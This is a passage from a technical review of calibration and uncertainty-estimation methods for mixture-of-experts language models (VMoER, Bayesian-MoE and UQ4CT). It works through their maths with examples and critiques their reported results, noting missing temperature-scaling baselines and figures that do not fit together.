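Mixtral needed 0.40 fewer options than Mistral-7B, but it was also almost 10 percentage points more accurate, and a more accurate model generally needs fewer options. Qwen-14B, a dense model with about the same accuracy as Mixtral, needed only 0.14 more options than Mixtral. Dense models can differ from each other by more than that. InternLM-7B needed 0.32 more options than Llama-2-7B despite being slightly more accurate. The comparison therefore gives little reason to credit the MoE design. The number of options also doesn't measure calibration. A fair test would be to train a dense model and an MoE model on the same data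 until they were equally accurate, then compare their calibration on familiar and shifted questions.

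## Treating the router's choice as uncertain

An ordinary router picks the K highest-scoring experts even when the scores at the cut-off are almost equal. *Variational Mixture-of-Experts Routing* (VMoER), which Li and Wicker presented at ICML 2026, replaces these fixed scores with a probability distribution. It keeps the experts and the original router frozen and trains small extra networks to estimate how uncertain the choice of experts is for each token. The method comes from Li's thesis, which tests more variants on a single model and gives more detail on what went wrong.

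### How noise changes the choice of experts

The motivating experiment used Granite, an IBM model with 3 billion parameters and 32 MoE layers. Each layer has 40 experts and runs 8 of them per token. Li and Wicker fine-tuned the model on OpenBookQA, added random noise to the token vectors entering one layer at a time, and compared the experts the router chose with and without the noise. They measured the overlap with *Jaccard similarity*, the number of experts in both sets divided by the number in at least one. If seven of the eight experts stay the same, the similarity is 7/9 = 0.78.

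In the ten layers they later modified, the average similarity was 0.946 at a noise level of 0.001, 0.650 at 0.005 and 0.422 at 0.010. By this report's own arithmetic, about six of the eight experts remained selected at 0.005, and about five at 0.010.

The noise is larger than it appears from these levels. At a level of 0.010, the noise in each coordinate has a standard deviation of 1% of the average token vector's length. Granite's vectors have 1,536 coordinates, so the whole noise vector is about √1536 ≈ 39 times as long as that, or 39% of the token vector's length. The figure is about 20% at 0.005 and 4% at the lowest level (own arithmetic). The router is therefore fairly stable under small noise and unstable under moderate noise.

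In the earlier four-expert example, the router chose experts 1 and 2. Changing the token vector from (1, 2) to (0.6, 2), a shift of 18% of its length, lowers expert 2's logit from 1.0 to 0.6 and raises expert 3's from 0.5 to 0.7, so the router chooses expert 3 instead of expert 2 (own arithmetic). A swap at the cut-off may not matter much, because the experts there have the smallest weights. Li and Wicker measured which experts ran but not whether the answers changed.

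A second experiment gives a more direct reason to expect better calibration. It replaced the top-K choice with random sampling in one layer at a time, so that experts with higher softmax shares were more likely to run. Mild randomness lowered ECE in most middle and later layers and barely changed accuracy, but in the first two layers it caused a large drop in accuracy. VMoER is meant to learn from data how much randomness to use for each token.

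### A bell curve over the router's logits

Another option is to treat the router's weights as uncertain. Li tested three such methods: dropout on the router, an ensemble of ten routers, and SWAG, which fits a bell curve to the weights that training passes through. However, a Granite router has 61,440 weights (own arithmetic), which affect the choice of experts only through 40 logits. The main variant of VMoER therefore models the logits directly.

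Write l₀ for the original router's logits on token vector u. A small network reads u and outputs a correction Δμ and a matrix L. The logits then follow a bell curve in N dimensions, one for each expert:

l ~ Normal(l₀ + Δμ, Σ), with Σ = LLᵀ.

Training adjusts only the small network, to maximise

E[ln p(y | l, u)] − β · KL.

The first term is the average log-probability of the right answer y when the logits are random, so it rewards good predictions. The KL term measures how far the learned bell curve is from a fixed one, the *prior*, which is centred on the original logits and gives each of them an independent variance of 1:

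KL = ½ (‖Δμ‖² + tr Σ − ln|Σ| − N).

Here tr Σ is the sum of the logits' variances and |Σ| is the determinant of Σ. The penalty is zero if the network makes no correction and keeps the prior's variances, and it grows as the network moves away from either. For a single expert, cutting the standard deviation from 1 to 0.1 raises the penalty by 1.81 (own arithmetic) before multiplying by β, which was typically 0.01 or 0.1. Training therefore favors reducing the variance only where random routing would noticeably harm the answer.

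The learned variance is low where noise in the routing would hurt predictions on the training data. The training objective does not make it high for unfamiliar inputs, since training includes none, so whether it rises on them has to be tested.

### Correlated experts

The simpler version of this variant treats the logits as independent. The *full-covariance* version also learns which logits tend to move together. Suppose two experts have mean logits of 1.0 and 0.5, each with a standard deviation of 1. If the logits vary independently, the second expert outranks the first in 36% of draws. With a correlation of 0.9, it does so in only 13% of draws, because the logits mostly rise and fall together (own arithmetic).

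For N experts, the matrix L has N(N + 1)/2 entries to predict, which is 820 for Granite's 40 experts. Li and Wicker consider this manageable because the models they tested have at most 64 routed experts per layer.

### One route per token

When the model is in use, each modified layer works as follows.

1. The original router computes l₀, and the small network computes Δμ and L.
2. The layer draws 35 random sets of logits from the bell curve.
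3. It applies the softmax to each set and averages the 35 results.
4. It picks the K experts with the highest average shares and runs them once.

The layer averages routing shares before it chooses experts, so the model never averages its answers over different routes. Suppose K = 1, and expert 1 is chosen in 60% of the draws and expert 2 in the other 40%. The model's confidence in answer B is 0.95 after expert 1 and 0.45 after expert 2. Averaging the answers would give 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.75. If expert 1 also has the higher average share, VMoER runs only that expert and gives 0.95 (own arithmetic).

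Li and Wicker acknowledge this as a deliberate bias. Choosing the top K experts separately for each draw could activate many more experts per token and lose the computational savings of sparse routing. Making the choice once, however, means that the experts the router nearly chose have no influence on the answer. VMoER can lower the model's confidence only by changing which experts run and how much weight each one gets, and both depend on what the small network learned in training.

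### A learned temperature for each token

The second variant of VMoER needs only one random draw. A small network predicts a temperature T(u) for each token, and the layer divides the original logits by it and draws K experts without replacement from the resulting softmax shares. In the four-expert example with K = 2, the probability of drawing the usual experts 1 and 2 is 0.72 at T = 0.5, 0.53 at T = 1 and 0.36 at T = 2 (own arithmetic).

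Training on right answers alone would push the temperature towards zero, where the random draw becomes the ordinary top-K choice. To counter this, the loss includes the term −β ln T, which rewards higher temperatures. This term stands in for a prior that gives every expert an equal chance, because moving closer to that prior increases the entropy of the routing shares.

This did not make training reliable. Li found that the temperature often collapsed towards zero, and Li and Wicker still list this as a limitation. Their stability results also suggest little randomness. On Granite at the lowest noise level, this variant chose nearly the same experts with and without noise (similarity 0.962). Two separate draws with substantial randomness would overlap less, so the temperatures were probably low unless both draws used the same random numbers (own inference).

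### Calibration on OpenBookQA

Li and Wicker tested VMoER on Granite (3 billion parameters), Qwen1.5-MoE (14 billion) and DeepSeek-MoE (16 billion). They made the baseline by fine-tuning each model with LoRA adapters for three epochs. They then froze the fine-tuned weights and trained the VMoER networks in the ten most noise-sensitive layers for up to ten more epochs. Each cell of the table gives accuracy, NLL and ECE on OpenBookQA.

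| Method | Granite | Qwen | DeepSeek |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original router | 0.746 / 1.38 / 0.252 | 0.804 / 1.37 / 0.127 | 0.802 / 1.12 / 0.168 |
| One fixed router temperature | 0.716 / 0.77 / 0.107 | 0.817 / 1.12 / 0.102 | 0.808 / 0.87 / 0.146 |
| Dropout on the router | 0.734 / 0.65 / 0.037 | 0.798 / 0.98 / 0.064 | 0.794 / 0.73 / 0.103 |
| SWAG on the router | 0.736 / 0.65 / 0.041 | 0.782 / 0.91 / 0.098 | 0.786 / 0.67 / 0.140 |
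| VMoER, independent logits | 0.742 / 0.65 / 0.026 | 0.796 / 0.72 / 0.028 | 0.788 / 0.48 / 0.067 |
| VMoER, full covariance | 0.740 / 0.65 / 0.015 | 0.802 / 0.69 / 0.014 | 0.800 / 0.45 / 0.054 |
| VMoER, learned temperature | 0.736 / 0.67 / 0.052 | 0.818 / 0.68 / 0.022 | 0.798 / 0.43 / 0.060 |

The full-covariance version had the lowest ECE on all three models and lost at most 0.6 percentage points of accuracy. The headline claim of a 94% reduction in calibration error is based on Granite, where ECE fell from 0.252 to 0.015. The reduction was 89% on Qwen and 68% on DeepSeek (own arithmetic).

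Granite's baseline was extremely overconfident. It was wrong on 25.4% of the questions and had an ECE of 0.252, which is about what a model with that error rate gets by giving almost every answer a confidence near 1. Its NLL of 1.38 is about what it would have got by assigning 0.25 to each of the four options (own arithmetic). Almost any method that lowered its confidence would have helped, and dropout on the router reduced ECE to 0.037.

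Results on three other question sets, each with its own fine-tuning, were similar for ECE but less so for accuracy. The full-covariance version had the lowest ECE in all 12 combinations of model and question set. But on the medical questions of MedMCQA, its accuracy fell from 0.550 to 0.494 on Granite, from 0.542 to 0.490 on Qwen and from 0.582 to 0.562 on DeepSeek. These drops don't fit the claim that the method improves calibration without degrading accuracy.

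### Differences too small for 500 questions

Each test set has 500 questions, and Li and Wicker do not state how many bins they used. At that size, a perfectly calibrated model with 75% accuracy would typically have an ECE of about 0.015 with one bin and 0.049 with ten. Granite's 0.015 and Qwen's 0.014 are at or below these values. The answers may have fallen into very few bins, or the low scores may be partly luck.

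The drop from 0.252 is far too large to be chance, but ECE can't reliably rank methods that score between 0.015 and 0.05 on a test of this size. Granite's 0.015 has a reported standard deviation of 0.008, but in the thesis Li averaged over five random passes through the same test questions, so the standard deviation doesn't include the variation that would come from using different questions.

NLL is a better guide here because small test sets don't inflate it. On Granite, dropout, SWAG and both bell-curve versions of VMoER all have an NLL of about 0.65, so there is no reason to prefer one on this measure. VMoER still has an advantage over dropout on the other two models, with an NLL of 0.69 against 0.98 on Qwen and 0.45 against 0.73 on DeepSeek.

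### The missing comparison with temperature scaling

"Temp-Scale", one of Li and Wicker's baselines, divides the router's logits by a fixed number and samples the experts at random. This changes which experts run, which is why it could lower Granite's accuracy from 0.746 to 0.716. The temperature scaling that Guo and colleagues introduced is a different method and can't change accuracy.

Neither the paper, including its appendices, nor the thesis tests ordinary temperature scaling, although Li calls it a very strong baseline. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, temperature scaling achieved most of the ECE improvement they got from Laplace-LoRA, and it might have done much the same here. The results therefore show that VMoER improves on an uncorrected model, but not that calibration requires changing the router.

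VMoER also lacks a control for its extra training. Its networks train for up to ten epochs after the baseline stops, and training ends early when the NLL on 50 validation questions stops improving. Part of the gain could come from the learned correction Δμ and this stopping rule rather than the random logits. Training the same correction without noise would show how much the random logits contribute.

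### Figures that don't fit together

Some of the published numbers are hard to reconcile. Confidence can't exceed 1, so a model that is always overconfident can't have an ECE above its error rate. Five of the 12 baseline results exceed this limit. On SciQ, for example, Qwen's baseline has an error rate of 0.128 and an ECE of 0.274, so it must have been underconfident on many answers. Li and Wicker, however, describe ordinary routers as overconfident. The published maximum calibration error for DeepSeek's baseline on MedMCQA is 1.462, but the gap between confidence and accuracy can't exceed 1.

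In the VMoER results, the full-covariance version of Granite has an error rate of 0.120, an ECE of 0.012 and an NLL of 0.122 on ARC-Challenge. A perfectly calibrated model with that error rate can't have an NLL below 0.166 (own arithmetic). An ECE of 0.012 leaves little room for the NLL to fall below that bound, yet the reported NLL does.

The Granite results also do not independently replicate the thesis. The OpenBookQA ECEs for dropout and the three VMoER versions are identical to three decimals in both works, although the two works describe different fine-tuning. In the thesis, Li trained adapters in the attention layers and then trained the routers. In the paper, the adapters are in the attention layers and the experts, and the routers stay frozen.

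### Detecting unfamiliar questions

All of these ECEs come from questions like those used for fine-tuning. For distribution shift, Li and Wicker report only how well an uncertainty score separates OpenBookQA questions from others, which doesn't show that the model is calibrated on the other questions. The table gives the AUROC for Granite after fine-tuning on OpenBookQA alone.

| Uncertainty score | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | MedMCQA | MMLU law | Average |
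| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original router, entropy | 0.612 | 0.633 | 0.679 | 0.683 | 0.652 |
| Dropout on the router, logit variance | 0.610 | 0.677 | 0.786 | 0.793 | 0.717 |
| Full covariance, router entropy | 0.615 | 0.652 | 0.692 | 0.677 | 0.659 |
| Full covariance, learned variance | 0.609 | 0.709 | 0.844 | 0.834 | 0.749 |
| Learned temperature, router entropy | 0.621 | 0.693 | 0.834 | 0.824 | 0.743 |
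| Learned temperature, the temperature itself | 0.502 | 0.498 | 0.512 | 0.523 | 0.509 |

The learned variance rises on unfamiliar questions, even though the objective doesn't require it to. It improves on the original router's entropy for medicine, law and, to a lesser extent, the harder science questions, but is no better on ARC-Easy, the closest of the four sets to the training data. Average results improved similarly on the other two models, from 0.677 to 0.773 on Qwen and from 0.637 to 0.733 on DeepSeek.

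Li and Wicker attribute the result partly to correlations between experts, which they say the learned variance captures. But their score is the trace of Σ, which sums the individual variances and ignores correlations. In the two-expert example, the score is 2 whether the correlation is 0 or 0.9. The version with independent logits also reached an average of 0.737, so learning the correlations added little to detection.

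Router entropy is also a weak baseline. Li tested the entropy of the model's output probabilities too, which any language model provides without changes to its router. For telling MedMCQA from OpenBookQA, the unmodified model's output entropy had an AUROC of 0.762, compared with 0.679 for its router entropy. The learned variance scored 0.844, which is 0.165 above router entropy but only 0.082 above output entropy. The full-covariance model's output entropy was slightly better, at 0.853. VMoER improved detection, but one could get the benefit from the modified model's ordinary output without using the router's variance.

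The headline claim of a 12% rise in AUROC appears to come from this thesis experiment, since 0.853 is 12% above 0.762. The averages in the paper's tables rise by 14 to 15% (own calculation), but that is relative to the weaker baseline.

For the learned-temperature variant, Li's thesis reports a router-entropy AUROC of 0.683 on MedMCQA, while the paper reports 0.834. The other router-level scores for this test agree. The paper computes the entropy after dividing the logits by the learned temperature, which may explain the difference. The temperature alone is no better than chance, as one would expect if it had collapsed.

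### Where the 38% stability gain comes from

According to Li and Wicker's abstract, VMoER improves routing stability by 38% across the models tested, but the paper's stability table doesn't contain this figure. Each cell in the table below gives the Jaccard similarity for the original router and for the full-covariance version.

| Noise level | Granite | Qwen | DeepSeek |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
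| 0.001 | 0.946 / 0.970 | 0.938 / 0.956 | 0.956 / 0.948 |
| 0.002 | 0.922 / 0.940 | 0.924 / 0.946 | 0.918 / 0.940 |
| 0.005 | 0.650 / 0.886 | 0.614 / 0.672 | 0.712 / 0.758 |
| 0.010 | 0.422 / 0.702 | 0.532 / 0.612 | 0.624 / 0.718 |

The closest match is Granite at a noise level of 0.005, where the similarity rises by 36%. Li's thesis reports a rise from 0.650 to 0.897, or 38%, for what appears to be the same comparison. The paper's comparison of layer choices lists a gain of 0.216 at this noise level, which implies a third value for the final similarity, 0.866.

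At the same noise level, the gain was 9% on Qwen and 6% on DeepSeek, by my calculation. The 38% figure therefore applies to one model at one noise level. At the smallest noise level, where the original routers were already stable, VMoER made DeepSeek's router slightly less stable.

Adding randomness to the router's weights also helped. On Granite at 0.005, dropout raised the similarity from 0.650 to 0.822, which by my calculation is nearly three-quarters of the full-covariance version's gain.

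### Which layers to modify

VMoER's results depend heavily on the choice of layers. Li and Wicker compared four sets of ten layers in Granite, using the full-covariance version.

| Modified layers | ECE, OpenBookQA | AUROC, OpenBookQA vs MMLU law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First ten | 0.242 | 0.698 |
| Middle ten | 0.193 | 0.736 |
| Last ten | 0.104 | 0.792 |
| Ten most sensitive to noise | 0.015 | 0.834 |

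A developer therefore has to run the noise test first and hope that it identifies the right layers. In Granite, the sensitive layers form clear groups near the start, in the middle and at the end. Li warns that layers in other MoE models may not differ so clearly, which would make it harder to know which ones to modify. Modifying only the last five layers, which requires no noise test, gave an ECE of 0.103.

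### Computation and memory

On Granite, the full-covariance version adds 1.07% to the computation per token, slightly more than the "less than 1%" in the abstract. The version with independent logits adds 0.77%, and the learned temperature adds 0.67%. Running the router 35 times with dropout or SWAG adds 2.32%. Training the extra networks took one to three hours per question set.

The memory comparison is less clear. Li and Wicker estimate that the full-covariance version needs 1.15% more memory and dropout 2.61% more, assuming dropout needs 35 copies of the router's weights to run in parallel. Li puts dropout's extra memory at zero, because it can switch off parts of the token vector and reuse the same weights. Dropout also needs no additional network, so it may be the more practical choice for Granite, where its NLL matched VMoER's.

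The full-covariance version would need much more computation on the largest current models because the number of entries in L grows with the square of the number of experts. It rises from 820 per token and layer with Granite's 40 experts to 73,920 with Kimi K2's 384 and about 402,000 with Kimi K3's 896 (own arithmetic). The other two versions avoid this growth. Li and Wicker plan to test models with more than 70 billion parameters and to go beyond multiple-choice questions. The method doesn't yet combine the variances at each token into a single confidence value for long written answers.

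## Treating the experts' weights as uncertain

Li and Wicker's VMoER treats the choice of experts as uncertain but keeps the experts' weights fixed, as if fine-tuning had determined them exactly. Bayesian-MoE, released as a preprint in November 2025, instead leaves the router unchanged and estimates how far each expert's weights could move without making the model fit the fine-tuning data much worse. If many plausible weights would give different answers to a question, the model's confidence on that question falls.

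The Laplace approximation represents uncertainty about a model's weights as a bell curve centered on their trained values. Laplace-LoRA applies it to small adapters added to a frozen model, while Bayesian-MoE applies it to existing weights in a mixture-of-experts model. Bayesian-MoE adds no trainable parameters and applies the approximation only after fine-tuning.

### The procedure

An expert is a small feed-forward network. Its first linear layer turns the token vector into activations, and its second multiplies them by a matrix W to produce the expert's output. Bayesian-MoE treats only W as uncertain.

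1. Run the fine-tuning data through the finished model. For every token that the router sends to expert e, record the activations a that enter W and the gradient g, which gives the sensitivity of the answer's log-probability to the expert's output.
2. Estimate the curvature F_e of the loss in this expert's weights from those tokens alone.
3. Compress F_e, because the full matrix is too large to store.
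4. Compute the covariance of the plausible weights, S_e = (F_e + λI)⁻¹, where 1/λ is the variance each weight would have without any data.
5. For a new question, compute the gradient J_e of the answer logits with respect to W for each active expert. The covariance of the logits is the sum of J_eᵀ S_e J_e over the active experts.
6. Average the answer probabilities over random logits with this covariance.

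Only the curvature and the final sum differ much from Laplace-LoRA, and both depend on the router's choices.

### Busy and rarely used experts

Each token adds curvature only to the experts that processed it. An expert that received many fine-tuning tokens therefore tends to have well-determined weights, while the variance of a rarely used expert's weights stays close to its starting value of 1/λ.

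Suppose λ = 1 and each token adds 0.1 to the curvature in the one direction that matters. After 990 tokens, an expert's variance in that direction is 1/(99 + 1) = 0.01. After 10 tokens, it is 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5. A two-option question with a logit difference of 2 gives a confidence of 0.88. Suppose two experts are active on this question, each with a sensitivity of 2.5. If both have processed 990 tokens, the total variance is 2 × 2.5² × 0.01 = 0.125 and the confidence stays at 0.88. If one has processed only 10, the variance is 0.06 + 3.13 = 3.19 and the confidence falls to 0.79 (own arithmetic).

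The main reason to expect the method to help under distribution shift is that unfamiliar questions might reach experts that fine-tuning hardly used. If they reach heavily used experts instead, the variance rises only when the new questions depend on directions in the weights that the fine-tuning data left undetermined.

The routing weights also affect the variance, because the layer multiplies each expert's output by its routing weight. An expert with a routing weight of 0.05 on a token has small gradients there, so it gains little curvature from that token during fitting. It also adds little variance on a new question when its routing weight is that low.

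### Why the curvature needs compressing

In round numbers, a medium-sized model might have 25 MoE layers of 60 experts, each expert with a matrix W that has 1,400 inputs and 2,000 outputs. Each W has 2.8 million weights, so the W matrices of all 1,500 experts have 4.2 billion. For comparison, Yang and colleagues applied Laplace-LoRA to about 6 million adapter weights in Llama-2-7B.

The full curvature matrix for one expert would have 2.8 million rows and columns, or 7.8 trillion entries. A *Kronecker-factored* approximation replaces it with two much smaller matrices:

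F_e ≈ A_e ⊗ G_e,

where A_e comes from the products aaᵀ of the activations and G_e from the products ggᵀ of the gradients. The Kronecker product ⊗ multiplies every entry of A_e by the whole of G_e. The approximation is exact for a single token, but over many tokens it ignores any link between which activations are large and which gradients are large.

The two factors have 1,400² + 2,000² = 5.96 million entries, about twice as many as W itself. Storing them for every expert would take 8.9 billion numbers, more than the weights they describe. Bayesian-MoE therefore keeps only a rank-10 approximation of each factor, which takes 10 × (1,400 + 2,000) = 34,000 numbers per expert and 51 million for the model (own arithmetic). A randomised algorithm updates this approximation as new activations and gradients arrive, without needing to form the full factors.

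Compression makes the result depend heavily on λ. Two rank-10 factors can describe curvature in at most 10 × 10 = 100 independent directions for each expert. In the rest of the 2.8 million directions, the variance stays at 1/λ, as if there had been no fine-tuning data. Answers to questions like those in the fine-tuning data may depend mostly on the 100 directions, but for other questions λ largely determines the size of the variance.

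By default, the developers choose λ from the training data, using a formula that includes the squared size of the experts' weights. This corresponds to a Gaussian prior centred on zero, which is sensible for a LoRA adapter because a weight of zero leaves the pre-trained model unchanged. But an expert whose W is zero outputs nothing, so a prior centred on the pre-trained weights would be a closer counterpart to Laplace-LoRA.

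### What the bell curves leave out

The method treats the weights of the router, the attention layers and each expert's first layer as certain, so the developers acknowledge that it may underestimate epistemic uncertainty. An expert that doesn't run on a question contributes nothing to the variance, even if the router almost chose it and it would have led to a different answer. A different W in an early layer could also change the token vector enough to send it to other experts in later layers. The calculation misses this switch because a gradient describes only smooth changes.

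The method also ignores correlations between experts. Suppose two experts, each with one weight, always ran together during fine-tuning, so the data determined only the sum of the two weights. Each weight has a curvature of 99 on its own, and λ = 1. The table compares the correct variance with the variance from treating the experts as independent (this report's calculation).

| New question uses | Correct variance | Variance with independent experts |
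| --- | --- | --- |
| Both experts, as in fine-tuning | 0.010 | 0.020 |
| Only one of them | 0.503 | 0.010 |

Ignoring the correlation doubles an already small variance on a familiar question, but makes the variance about 50 times too small on a question that the router sends to only one of the pair. Distribution shift can be expected to produce new combinations of experts, so ignoring the correlation could do the most harm where the method should be most useful.

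### Results on familiar questions

The developers fine-tuned Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-MoE for 5,000 steps and tested them on multiple-choice questions. The table gives their reported ECEs for test questions that resemble the fine-tuning data.

| Method | Qwen: OpenBookQA | ARC-Challenge | MMLU | DeepSeek: OpenBookQA | ARC-Challenge | MMLU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain fine-tuned model | 0.161 | 0.310 | 0.140 | 0.164 | 0.233 | 0.101 |
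| Test-time dropout | 0.150 | 0.296 | 0.143 | 0.134 | 0.304 | 0.151 |
| Checkpoint ensemble | 0.121 | 0.270 | 0.122 | 0.124 | 0.203 | 0.088 |
| Ensemble | 0.133 | 0.219 | 0.135 | 0.136 | 0.165 | 0.098 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 0.064 | 0.094 | 0.123 | 0.068 | 0.092 | 0.135 |
| Bayesian-MoE | 0.058 | 0.075 | 0.115 | 0.059 | 0.081 | 0.115 |

Taken at face value, the results show that most of the improvement comes from using a Laplace approximation at all, and that applying it to experts instead of adapters adds little. On OpenBookQA with Qwen, Laplace-LoRA lowers ECE by 0.097 and Bayesian-MoE lowers it by a further 0.006, which is too small a difference to distinguish the two methods on a test of 500 questions. Bayesian-MoE's log loss is also only slightly lower, at 0.60 compared with 0.65 for Laplace-LoRA and 0.99 for the plain model.

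MMLU is an exception on DeepSeek. Bayesian-MoE's ECE there is 0.115, higher than that of the plain model and both kinds of ensemble. The developers write that the method has the lowest ECE on every benchmark in their DeepSeek results under distribution shift, but their table of those results shows the same order on MMLU, with 0.118 for Bayesian-MoE and 0.104 for the plain model.

### Baselines that match another model's

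The Qwen comparison has a more basic problem. In 2023, Yang and colleagues had published results for the same five baselines on Llama-2-7B, a dense model from a different company. The two tables share five datasets: two sizes of WinoGrande, the two versions of ARC, and OpenBookQA. On these, all 25 baseline accuracies listed for Qwen1.5-MoE are identical to those for Llama-2-7B, to a tenth of a percentage point. Most of the ECEs are also identical, including the 0.161, 0.133 and 0.064 on OpenBookQA. A few figures differ, such as Laplace-LoRA's ECE on the smaller WinoGrande set, which is 0.021 for Llama and 0.052 for Qwen.

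Two models with different designs and training are unlikely to agree this closely. Until someone explains the match, the Qwen table can't show how much Bayesian-MoE improves on the alternatives, because it is unclear whether the baseline results come from the same model as the Bayesian-MoE results.

The DeepSeek figures are a questionable substitute. For all six methods, DeepSeek's accuracy is exactly 3.0 percentage points above Qwen's on the smaller WinoGrande set and exactly 1.0 point above it on the medium set (own comparison). In separate evaluations, the gap would normally vary by method.

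### Leaving out a quarter of the layers

To find out which layers matter, the developers divided each model's layers into four consecutive quarters and left the experts in one quarter out of the Laplace approximation. They report these ECEs on OpenBookQA:

| Quarter left out | Qwen | DeepSeek |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.058 | 0.059 |
| First | 0.135 | 0.152 |
| Second | 0.096 | 0.101 |
| Third | 0.079 | 0.087 |
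| Fourth | 0.066 | 0.071 |
| All (plain model) | 0.161 | 0.164 |

Leaving out the first quarter removes 75% of the improvement on Qwen and 89% on DeepSeek, while leaving out the last quarter barely matters (own arithmetic). The developers conclude that early experts hold more information relevant to uncertainty, and suggest treating them first when memory is short. But the method adds up variance over the layers, and an overconfident model needs a certain amount of it. Early experts may simply contribute the most, because a change in their output passes through every later layer. If so, a smaller λ, which widens all the bell curves, might make up for the missing quarter. The developers did not test their advice directly by treating only the first quarter.

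VMoER had the opposite pattern on Granite, where modifying the last ten layers reduced ECE much more than modifying the first ten. The two methods were tested on different models, but they also affect the computation differently. Random routing in an early layer changes which experts run and disturbs every later layer. Bayesian-MoE runs the unchanged network once and adds randomness only to the final logits, so early layers can contribute uncertainty without damaging the answer.

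### Temperature scaling is missing again

The developers list temperature scaling among their baselines, but their main tables don't include it. It would fit most naturally into their second experiment, where they chose λ on held-out training questions, because the same questions would have been enough to fit a temperature. With λ chosen this way, the ECE of Bayesian-MoE on OpenBookQA fell from 0.058 to 0.052 with Qwen and from 0.059 to 0.042 with DeepSeek, but DeepSeek's accuracy also fell, from 0.817 to 0.792.

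Yang and colleagues did compare Laplace-LoRA with temperature scaling. On OpenBookQA, their plain model had an ECE of 0.098, which temperature scaling lowered to 0.072 and Laplace-LoRA to 0.035. Log loss differed less, at 0.71, 0.67 and 0.62 in the same order. Whether a bell curve over the experts' weights would improve on temperature scaling by a similar amount is an open question.

The held-out results for DeepSeek on ARC-Challenge are inconsistent. The developers report an accuracy of 0.488, an ECE of 0.058 and a log loss of 0.4. When a model picks a wrong option, the right one has a probability of at most 0.5, so the log loss for that question is at least 0.69. With 51.2% of answers wrong, these questions add at least 0.35 to the average. The ECE also limits the mean confidence to 0.488 + 0.058 = 0.546, so the right answers can't all have high confidence, and they add at least 0.25. The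 log loss therefore can't be below about 0.61 (own arithmetic). The table gives a margin of ±0.0 for the reported 0.4, and rounding can't explain the gap.

### Results under distribution shift

For the shifted test, the developers fine-tuned on OpenBookQA and measured calibration on the other datasets. Yang and colleagues ran a typical test of this kind on Llama-2-7B, which they also fine-tuned on OpenBookQA and then tested on ARC and four subject areas from MMLU.

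| Llama-2-7B | OpenBookQA | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | Computer science | Engineering | Law | Health |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy, plain model | 0.787 | 0.777 | 0.679 | 0.420 | 0.412 | 0.374 | 0.483 |
| ECE, plain model | 0.161 | 0.158 | 0.222 | 0.342 | 0.384 | 0.352 | 0.342 |
| ECE, Laplace-LoRA | 0.064 | 0.062 | 0.088 | 0.158 | 0.255 | 0.247 | 0.179 |

Laplace-LoRA roughly halved ECE in computer science and health, but its ECE in law was still almost four times as high as on OpenBookQA. The Gaussian distribution over the adapter weights widened the spread of predictions on unfamiliar questions, but not enough to match the fall in accuracy.

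The table for Qwen1.5-MoE looks quite different. Each cell gives two ECEs for the same dataset, the first after fine-tuning on that dataset and the second after fine-tuning on OpenBookQA instead.

| Dataset | Plain model | Laplace-LoRA | Bayesian-MoE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WinoGrande, small | 0.312 / 0.306 | 0.052 / 0.051 | 0.031 / 0.030 |
| WinoGrande, medium | 0.230 / 0.219 | 0.074 / 0.070 | 0.065 / 0.062 |
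| ARC-Easy | 0.134 / 0.130 | 0.054 / 0.052 | 0.049 / 0.048 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.310 / 0.298 | 0.094 / 0.090 | 0.075 / 0.072 |
| MMLU | 0.140 / 0.134 | 0.123 / 0.118 | 0.115 / 0.110 |

Under shift, ECE is slightly lower for all six methods on all five datasets, even though accuracy is always lower too. Each of the 30 shifted ECEs has the same ± figure as its familiar counterpart. Within each dataset, all six shifted ECEs equal the familiar ones multiplied by a single factor and rounded. The factor is 0.98 for the small WinoGrande set, 0.95 for the medium one, 0.97 for ARC-Easy, and 0.96 for ARC-Challenge and MMLU (own arithmetic). Separate evaluations of differently fine-tuned models would be unlikely to produce this pattern.

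On DeepSeek-MoE, the 30 ± figures also match those for familiar questions, but every ECE is 0.001 to 0.016 higher under shift. Neither table can therefore be used as evidence that Bayesian-MoE stays calibrated on unfamiliar questions. The derivation doesn't depend on these numbers. Anyone with the two open models could test the method by running it, the baselines and a fitted temperature on the same fine-tuned weights.

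## Training a mixture of adapters to match its own accuracy

VMoER and Bayesian-MoE both estimate uncertainty after fine-tuning, and both need a base model that already has experts. *Functional-Level Uncertainty Quantification for Calibrated Fine-Tuning on LLMs* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces UQ4CT, which instead adds small experts to an ordinary dense model. Ordinary training doesn't tie a router's weights to whether the answer will be right, so UQ4CT adds a loss that trains them to match the model's accuracy.

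### How the router's weights become a score

UQ4CT builds on MixLoRA, which attaches a router and several LoRA adapters, which serve as the experts, to each weight matrix it adapts. In Llama-3.1-8B, Niu and colleagues adapt seven matrices in each of the 32 layers. Each matrix gets eight adapters of rank 16, and the router selects two of them for each token. The base model stays frozen.

For a multiple-choice question, UQ4CT adds four steps to ordinary fine-tuning:

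1. At the position where the model gives its answer, apply a softmax to the router logits in each layer and add up the two largest shares.
2. Average these sums over the layers. The result is the router score F, which Niu and colleagues call functional-level confidence.
3. Set c = 1 if the model's answer is right and c = 0 if it is wrong.
4. Add (c − F)² to the training loss.

Suppose a model has only two layers. In one, the router's logits are 2, 1 and six zeros, so the top two shares are 0.46 and 0.17, which sum to 0.63. In the other, all eight logits are equal, so the top two shares sum to 0.25. The score is the mean of the two sums, 0.44. If the answer is right, the added loss is 0.31 and training raises the score. If the answer is wrong, the added loss is 0.19 and training lowers it (own arithmetic).

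The full loss also includes the usual log loss and a small term that spreads use across the adapters. This term applies to average use over a batch, so the router can still concentrate on two adapters for any one token.

Niu and colleagues justify the score by arguing that a larger weight on an expert means more certainty about that expert. They also show that small changes to the model roughly correspond to changes in the routing weights, if each layer alters its input only slightly. This derivation would allow any linear combination of the weights, so using the sum of the top two is a design choice.

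### Why the best score is the chance of being right

The added loss is the Brier score with F as the reported probability. This is a proper scoring rule, so if the answer has probability p of being right, the expected loss is lowest at F = p. This proof depends on several assumptions about the router and the data.

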